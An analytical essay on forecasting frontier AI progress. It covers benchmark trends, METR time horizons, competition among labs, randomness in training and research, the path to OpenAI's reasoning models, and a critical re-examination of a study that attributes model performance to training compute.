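*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places in November. A score of about 174 for either would be five points above the simple extrapolation and at the edge of the prediction interval. If two or three of those points came from revisions to the scale, the rest would be an ordinary error of about two months. To separate the revisions from the forecast error, a forecaster would have to refit the trend with the older models' current scores instead of comparing November's scores with September's trend line.

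### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. For example, a model with a five-hour horizon completes roughly half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

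This measure also shows a fairly regular trend with a break. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the labs' spending on compute.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast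 much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model might have been barely better than its predecessor or 13 times better, so a forecast can be hard to score even after the model is out. The interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long people would need for them, and was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

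METR has twice changed its tasks to keep up with improving models. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new horizons fell within the old intervals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The original plot had shown horizons doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

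The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long, but they would still double at the same rate. An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious. For instance, METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

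Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of any fast rise on METR's chart may therefore be due to the tasks rather than the models.

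### Progress on what

Both trends rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up after 2024 in several measures, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Results on METR's new tasks partly support that warning. When models had to design evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

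*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. The comparison uses the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's measure from ECI scores gave 26.7 hours for the frontier of 1 September, while the internal figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

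Part of this gap may exist because the companies count impossible internal tasks as failures, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of a company's tasks could not be done by anyone, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its horizon would then look very short however capable it was. Impossible tasks are a weaker explanation for the slow growth, unless their share was also rising.

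Hong's results support the same conclusion as Naam's. She gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. A forecast of the ECI can therefore be accurate but of little use for predicting how soon a business can hand over a whole job to AI.

### Why one lab's bad year hardly slows the frontier

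The frontier is the best result from any of several labs, so it can be steadier than each lab's own results. Suppose five equally good labs follow the same trend, and each lab's best model misses it by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five will be 3.5 points above the trend on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.0 points, although each lab has only a 20% chance of having the best model.

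| Equal labs | Average lead of the best over the trend | Standard deviation of the best score | Each lab's chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 10% |

If there were only one lab, a failed project would slow the best model's improvement that year. With five labs, another lab will usually have done well, and the chance that all five fall below the trend is 1 in 32. The best score therefore becomes easier to predict as more labs compete, although it becomes harder to tell which lab will lead. The average gap between first and second place among the five is 2.0 points, or seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

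Real labs' errors are correlated because the labs buy chips from the same suppliers, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Suppose half the variance of each lab's error comes from a shock that hits all five. Because the shock moves all five scores together, the standard deviation of the best score rises from 2.0 to 2.6, which makes the pace of progress harder to forecast. The gap between first and second place shrinks to 1.4 points. But the shock affects every lab equally, so each still has a 20% chance of leading, and the leader is no easier to forecast.

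The ECI data fit this picture only partly. Over the quarters in the table above, gains had a standard deviation of 4.2 points for Google's best model and 2.6 for Anthropic's, compared with 2.0 for the frontier. Google gained 7.2 points in the quarter to December 2025 and then only 1.6 over the next six months, while the frontier rose by more than 7. But OpenAI's gains were as steady as the frontier's. OpenAI held the record on every date except the last, so much of the frontier's steadiness in this period came from OpenAI's models.

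The other labs mattered more as possible replacements for OpenAI. From December 2024 onwards, the best model from any other company was never more than 3.6 points behind the frontier on those dates. If OpenAI had stopped releasing models and its rivals had carried on exactly as they did, the frontier would have been delayed by about three months at most. The actual delay would probably have been longer, because the rivals learned from what OpenAI released.

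### When the trend itself changes

Having several labs does not make progress steadier when they all speed up or slow down together. A forecaster who assumes an improvement of 6 points a year when the true rate has become 14 will be 8 points too low after one year and 16 after two.

Such a break is also hard to recognise early. The change from 6 to 14 points a year adds 2 points a quarter, the same size as an ordinary quarterly shock. After a year, the change has added 8 points, while ordinary shocks would typically add up to 4. So even with a perfect estimate of the old trend, a forecaster would need about a year of data to be fairly confident that the rate had changed.

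Another break may already be under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

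The estimate comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and includes models the company has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Epoch AI's public data are also inconclusive. The last three records up to June 2026 were all slightly above the line, but no model set a new record that summer. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

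Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of AI progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to around ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

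If better models keep speeding up the research that produces them, the rate of improvement will keep rising, and a straight line fitted to past scores will underestimate future ones by a growing amount. If compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck instead, the pace will settle at a new level or fall back. Forecasters close to the subject had not expected even the initial speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

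## Trial, error and luck in AI research

The AI frontier has improved at a fairly regular pace, even though the sceptics' two premises are largely true: labs find new methods by experiment, and nobody can schedule the breakthroughs. Experiments can surprise researchers in several ways. Two runs of the same recipe can give different results, an idea can turn out to be bad, or a method can help a small model and do nothing for a large one. Some of these surprises nearly cancel out over a year's work, which helps explain the regular pace, but others can change the trend or decide who leads.

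### Two runs of the same recipe

Before training starts, software fills the network with random weights and shuffles the data. A number called the seed determines both, so researchers can measure the effect of luck by changing only the seed.

In pre-training, the random seed hardly affects the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that five models with 300 million parameters, trained with different seeds, had final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. According to the formula of Hoffmann's team, training such a model on 1.5% more data would lower its loss by roughly the same amount.

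Benchmark scores vary more, especially on single tests. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 64.8%, 63.1% and 63.4% on a test of common-sense questions, but averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6% over ten tests, because good luck on one test offset bad luck on another. These runs shared the first 90% of their training, so they understate the variation. Three fully separate runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) still averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found much larger swings on individual benchmarks across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with different random seeds.

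Even when a lab stops training can slightly affect a model's test scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model from a single training run. The copies' scores on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 percentage points.

Some training runs go badly wrong, for instance when the loss suddenly jumps partway through. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein trained 45 small models with new seeds and found that all but a few outliers developed in the same way. Larger models can become unstable in ways that small ones do not, though earlier research cited in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that warning signs can appear inside the network beforehand. Engineers who catch the problem can resume from a saved copy, which takes extra time and computing power but need not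 spoil the model.

Reinforcement learning is less stable. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), three runs of one recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model solved 19.0%, 13.2% and 21.4% of a set of hard problems. With another method and another model of similar size, one of the three runs fell to 0.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning can be erratic too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeat runs differed by about twice the benchmark's usual 3.4-point margin of error. The project's earlier comparisons of recipes had assumed that a repeat would give the same score.

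But much of what looks like bad luck comes from the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studied reinforcement learning runs in which the model's performance suddenly collapsed. At each step size that led to a collapse, all three random seeds failed in the same batch of training data, so engineers could learn to avoid those settings. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, by contrast, runs of one recipe either collapsed or reached the study's best result for that training signal, though the paper has only six observations of this. Scores also seem to vary less in larger models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters, compared with about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion.

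Some of the variation comes from the test rather than from training. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports results for finished models that were tested four times on the same mathematics competition. One averaged 54.2% and another 50.8%, but their scores moved by six to eight points between rounds. With that much noise, the weaker model would outscore the stronger one in more than a third of single rounds.

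These measurements come from models far smaller than those at the frontier, where a lab can't afford to repeat a full training run just to measure luck. If larger models behave similarly, seeds explain very little of the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models. A lab can also abandon a bad reinforcement learning run and start again. This kind of luck matters mainly when two rivals are almost level, because it can then decide which one tops a particular benchmark.

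### Choosing between ideas

Researchers are much worse at guessing which idea will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The specialists had written 19 papers each on average. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). Counting only the specialist who turned out to be most accurate in each topic raised this to only 60%.

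With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so they may have had some skill. But they didn't agree much with one another. Each expert's answer matched the majority of their group 75% of the time, and five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

The test was also harder than a research leader's job in some ways. Both ideas in each pair had appeared in a published paper, so the test didn't measure how well the experts could spot hopeless ones. They spent nine minutes on each pair and could not run a quick trial.

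Better information can reduce some of this uncertainty. Wen's team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. Its accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs rose from about 52%, close to guessing, to 77%. It got 64.4% on the 45 pairs that the experts had judged and 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen before. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that smaller models trained on past results matched or beat frontier models that had no such training. A large lab could go further than either study because it has records of its own failed experiments, most of which never appear in papers.

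Predicting whether and when an advance will happen is harder than choosing between two given ideas. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 advances in eight sciences, published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six AI models about advances that came after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time when told what the advance would achieve. But none of the six models was right more than 53% of the time when asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

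The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4. Part of that bias arises because the test includes only advances that had already happened by March 2026, so a prediction could be years too late but not years too early.

CUSP tests AI models and covers science in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how well people forecast AI research. Still, an AI forecaster before reasoning models faced a similar gap between the two kinds of question. They might have expected reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, with no idea whether it would take one year or ten.

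### Whether a method works at full scale

A lab can test an idea on a small model, but the method that works best there may not work best at full size. Nguyen notes that conclusions about which method is best often change when researchers alter the experimental settings, and scale is one of the most expensive settings to alter.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this problem at Meta and several universities, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time. They fitted the share of problems a model solves to this formula:

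R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used for it. A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute, M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods both start at 0.20 with B = 1. One learns quickly (M = 1,000 GPU-hours) but has a ceiling of 0.52, and the other learns more slowly (M = 3,000) but has a ceiling of 0.61.

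| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 6,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A lab that compared two methods' scores after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one if the slower method eventually scored higher. It might notice this if it ran each method for longer and fitted a curve to the scores. Khatri's team found that some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot.

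The two ceilings in this example come from a real case, in which the software that generated a model's answers and the software that trained it gave slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeat runs differed by only about 0.02, so the increase is unlikely to be luck. Few people would have guessed from theory that rounding mattered so much.

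Once the researchers had a stable recipe, they could predict its results well. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the extrapolated curve closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Both forecasts cover less than a threefold increase in compute and continue a run that was already going well. Some of the design choices they tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a shorter trial would have missed.

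Small trials can also help a lab choose its pre-training data, but their reliability depends on the benchmark. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets and tested whether the small ones could identify the best data for a model with 1 billion parameters. This took little compute for some benchmarks, but for others, such as a test of social situations, the small models were unreliable at every size. Heineman's team found that small trials were more reliable on benchmarks where the differences between models were large relative to the noise. This ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in how often small trials chose correctly. A lab can therefore make its small trials more reliable by choosing better benchmarks, but both studies tested only models far smaller than those at the frontier.

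### How OpenAI found reasoning models

OpenAI's researchers have described the path to its first reasoning model, o1, in two interviews. In one, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, who had built AI systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, recalled a meal with Sutskever in late 2021. Brown said that language models would need a general way to reason and that finding one would take a long time. In the games he had studied, letting a program think before it acted helped as much as making it a thousand to a hundred thousand times larger. Sutskever agreed that models would need a general way to reason but thought finding one might not be so hard. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it, with some success.

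Much of the work over the following years failed. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said he had been less confident than Brown at first. He had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models' mathematics, and his team had built several specialised systems for it. The researchers wanted a model to notice its own mistakes and try another approach, and they discussed at length how to make it do so. Eventually they tried letting the model think for longer, at least as a baseline. After various fixes, a model trained this way beat all the specialised systems on mathematics tests. It had also started to correct its own mistakes, though nobody had designed a way to make it do so.

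Brown was convinced by October or November 2023, when he saw what he called "very conclusive signs of life". His colleagues still argued about how important the result was and how much compute to take from other projects. Some valued reinforcement learning mainly as a way to get more out of limited data. One researcher left for a rival lab, believing that OpenAI was overrating the result. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 was the first model to beat experts with PhDs on a benchmark of difficult science questions. According to Brown, the rival lab then redirected its research towards reasoning, and his former colleague realised that the result was important.

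When o1 surprised the public, some people at OpenAI had expected something like it for about ten months. A forecaster with access to the company in November 2023 would have had good reason to expect faster progress, although the departing researcher saw similar evidence and drew the opposite conclusion. Before 2023, even the people doing the work didn't know which version would succeed. Both interviews took place after the project had worked, so they may make the path look clearer than it was. Akkaya admitted to being wrong several times about the route to general AI, including in an early bet on robotics.

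The timing was only partly luck, because the method needed a good enough model to start from. Brown thought that reasoning might have arrived somewhat earlier, but that trying it on GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing. Scaling up pre-training, which labs could plan, therefore helped determine when the breakthrough became possible.

### GPT-4.5

Judged by its loss, the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 worked. The model had a lower loss than GPT-4o and was more capable. It disappointed because it came out in February 2025, two months after the full version of o1, which was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss.

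Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

Some people at OpenAI had doubted that pre-training alone would be enough. Sutskever agreed with Brown about this in late 2021, more than three years before GPT-4.5 came out. Brown also recalled that OpenAI put most of its resources into scaling up its existing method, while leaving some researchers free to look for another. OpenAI could not use a scaling law to predict whether another method would be ahead by the time the model was ready. Any lab that commits to a project lasting a year or more takes this risk, however well it forecasts the project itself.

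### What labs spend on experiments

Labs spend far more compute on finding out what works than on training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. Its estimates have wide margins of error and cover slightly different periods between 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
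|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Not all of the remaining spending went on trial and error. It also covered generating synthetic training data, training models that the companies never released, and what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which are experiments that prepare for a final run. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so the difference in computing work is smaller than the difference in spending.

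Even so, these figures weaken the sceptic's third premise, that any lab may make the next breakthrough. If nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, a lab that can afford to test more of them has a better chance of finding a good one. OpenAI's 2024 budget was more than 20 times that of either Chinese company. Sutskever's examples of AlexNet and the transformer show that an important experiment can be cheap, but they don't show how many cheap experiments failed first.

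Small teams can also depend heavily on a large lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three researchers worked on the final two months of the effort that won OpenAI a gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. They relied on systems that other OpenAI teams had built for training and running models.

AI agents are now increasing the number of experiments that labs run. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, and that its researchers were running more experiments. More trials should make a lab's progress steadier from year to year, if it has enough chips to run them and no single result accounts for most of the progress.

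### How small improvements add up

The main reply to the sceptic is that progress doesn't depend on any one experiment. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. By early 2025, programmers had cut the time fifteenfold through 21 successive changes. These affected almost every part of the process, including how training adjusts the weights, the network's design and the precision of the arithmetic. On average, each made training only about 14% faster.

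If each contribution had been uncertain by as much as its average size, independently of the others, the 21 changes together would typically have made training between 8 and 27 times faster. If one change with the same relative uncertainty had produced the whole gain, the typical range would have run from no improvement to more than 200 times faster. The contest leaves out the many changes that failed, and some that worked may not help larger models. But a lab doesn't need to know which ideas will succeed if it tries enough of them and a fairly stable share succeed.

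Even the transformer was a more gradual advance than it seems. Researchers had introduced its central mechanism, attention, about three years before the 2017 paper combined it with several other ideas. There was no obvious sudden drop in the loss of the best language models when the transformer arrived, although it may have started to fall faster.

But many small improvements do not cancel out the uncertainty from a possible large one. Suppose a lab makes 20 independent small improvements in a year, each worth an average of 0.3 ECI points with a standard deviation of 0.3. It also has a one-in-five chance of finding a method worth 8 points, which is about how much the yearly pace of progress increased with reasoning models. The small improvements add an average of 6 points in total, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The possible breakthrough has a standard deviation of 3.2 points and accounts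 for about 85% of the variance in the year's progress. The sceptic is therefore right that large breakthroughs make progress hard to predict, even if most of the progress in an ordinary year comes from small improvements.

### When several labs look for the same idea

Having more labs makes the date of a breakthrough easier to predict, but not which lab will make it. Suppose a lab working alone would need five years on average to find a method, with the same chance of success at every moment. The chance that it hasn't found the method after two years is 67%. If five such labs search independently, the chance that none has found it by then is 14%, and the first discovery comes after one year on average. Each lab has a 20% chance of being first. If nobody copied the discovery, a second lab would find the method 15 months later on average.

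Real labs often come closer together than that, partly because they build on the same published work and have models of similar strength. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad two days after OpenAI did, too soon to have copied OpenAI. Other researchers also published power laws for an older type of language model in 2017, more than two years before Kaplan's paper on scaling laws. OpenAI gained more from the idea because it was willing to spend heavily on it.

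The reasoning models that followed o1 are weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery. At least one rival changed direction only after OpenAI's announcement, so the first reasoning models may have come out close together more because of copying than because of independent work.

Competition also offers little protection when every lab relies on the same approach. When pre-training losses were barely falling at OpenAI and Anthropic, a forecast that relied on better pre-training would have been wrong about both companies. Their models kept improving because of post-training, including the reasoning method that OpenAI's staff were still arguing about in 2023.

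## How much of a model's performance comes from computing power

The argument that forecasters can predict which lab will lead from the chips each one has depends heavily on a study by Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They also found that compute explains only about a third of the differences between models in general. Both can be true because the larger figure mostly describes how the best models improved over two years, while the smaller one describes why models differ from one another.

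### The regression

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether the leading developers have a "secret sauce", meaning techniques their rivals lack, or simply use more compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated each model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens, then fitted this equation:

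ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. Training compute is c, and β is the increase in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect, ν, is the same for all of a company's models. The model effect, ε, is whatever remains.

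The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

Separating the factors' contributions is harder because they overlap. If one company's models are large and score well, either the company or the compute could explain the scores. The study used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Over all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%, which left 47% as model effects. Among 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45%. Across the study's four samples, the developers' share ranged from 14% to 34% and the share of model effects from 32% to 47%.

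Those model effects can be very large. After adjusting for the developer and release date, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was a factor of 186, perhaps because some developers had focused on mathematics.

### Improvement over time and gaps between rivals

The 80–90% figure comes from the best models at the start and end of the period. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, with nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The study attributed 77% of the first model's performance to compute and 88% of the second's. It also broke down the improvement between them (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding):

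| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

Compute is credited with so much of models' performance because it grew so much, but labs competing in the same month differ far less in how much they have. If one lab has 1.5 times as much compute as another, the equation gives it an advantage of only 0.14 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 53%. A 41-fold difference in efficiency gives an advantage of 1.27, enough to raise a score from 35% to 65%. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), the university's summary of the study, says that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This doesn't imply that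 compute also explains the ranking of the labs.

The simple calculation below shows how much a compute advantage might help. It assumes that two labs with equal developer effects each release one model, and that their model effects are independent and normally distributed. The middle column uses the spread of model effects that the study found. The last column uses half that spread, because the study's sample included experimental and specialised models, and labs' flagship models probably differ less.

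| Compute advantage | Chance of having the better model | Chance if model effects vary half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 58% | 65% |
| 3 times | 70% | 86% |
| 10 times | 87% | 99% |

A lab's computing power is good evidence of whether it can compete at the frontier, but much weaker evidence of whether it will be ahead of another well-funded lab.

The model effect includes chance, but also deliberate specialisation, careful engineering and anything else the equation leaves out, so sceptics can't count all of it as luck. Because each developer effect is fixed for the whole period, a technique that a lab discovers halfway through shows up partly as a model effect in its later models. Random seeds have only a small effect on pre-training, which suggests that chance accounts for little of a 41-fold gap. A lab's own engineers may also have expected a model effect that outsiders couldn't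 predict.

### Converting a developer effect into compute

A developer effect is easier to understand as a compute multiplier, M. Multiplying a model's compute by M raises its log-odds by β log₁₀(M). Setting that equal to the developer effect gives:

M = 10^(ν/β)

DeepSeek's coefficient is 0.282. Dividing it by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is about 2.3. A typical small developer, the study's point of comparison, would therefore need about 2.3 times DeepSeek's compute to get the same score.

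The next table does the same for other companies. The ranges come from adding and subtracting about two standard errors, treating β as exact.

| Developer | Coefficient | Standard error | Compute multiplier | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
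| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The study therefore can't establish that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI uses compute more efficiently than a small developer. One likely reason is that these labs' models are much larger, so a small error in β becomes a large one when the equation estimates what a small developer would have achieved with thousands of times its usual compute.

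Forecasting which company will lead requires comparing the big labs. The coefficients for OpenAI and Anthropic differ by 0.065, which is equivalent to using 1.2 times as much compute. An error in β would affect both labs in much the same way, so this difference may be more reliable than either estimate alone. But the study doesn't report how uncertain the difference is.

Microsoft's multiplier needs a different caution because its small Phi models learned partly from text written by other AI models, and the equation doesn't count the compute that went into those teachers. Copying a teacher can save a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT, an early model of this kind, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their efficiency estimates for this reason.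 A lab can more easily use this method to approach a teacher's performance with little compute than to surpass every available teacher.

### Problems with the compute figures

Mertens and colleagues needed a compute figure for every model, but the closed labs don't publish theirs, so for 16 models they relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. The site estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^26, about a tenth as much. With Epoch AI's figure, compute at the frontier grew about 480-fold, not 5,000-fold. If β stays the same, compute then accounts for 83% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, down from more than 100%.

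The study also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the highest-scoring model, at 73.2%. Compute contributed 1.5 to the increase in log-odds. The appendix gives the total increase as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the two models' scores imply 1.8. With either total, compute was the largest contributor.

But the study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 looks wrong. The study used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 3.3 × 10^24 and rates that estimate as confident. The study probably counted all of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same β, compute would account for only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3 would also be too low.

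These checks are rough, because correcting the data would also change β. They suggest that compute was still the main reason for the improvement up to GPT-4.5, but that its share depends heavily on which models the researcher compares and whose estimates they use.

Some evidence also suggests that extra compute helps less near the frontier. When the study split the major developers' models by size, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half and only 0.47 in the larger half. If the largest models' compute was overestimated, that would produce some of the difference, so the true difference may be smaller.

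The sample is also old for this field, ending in March 2025. It leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the researchers had no data on the compute they used while answering. When the researchers added these models back, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an estimate that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer. The sample therefore provides little evidence about whether compute has explained progress at the frontier since reasoning models became the norm.

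### Grok 4 and GPT-5

More recent models include some clear exceptions to the rule that more training compute produces a better model. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
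| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

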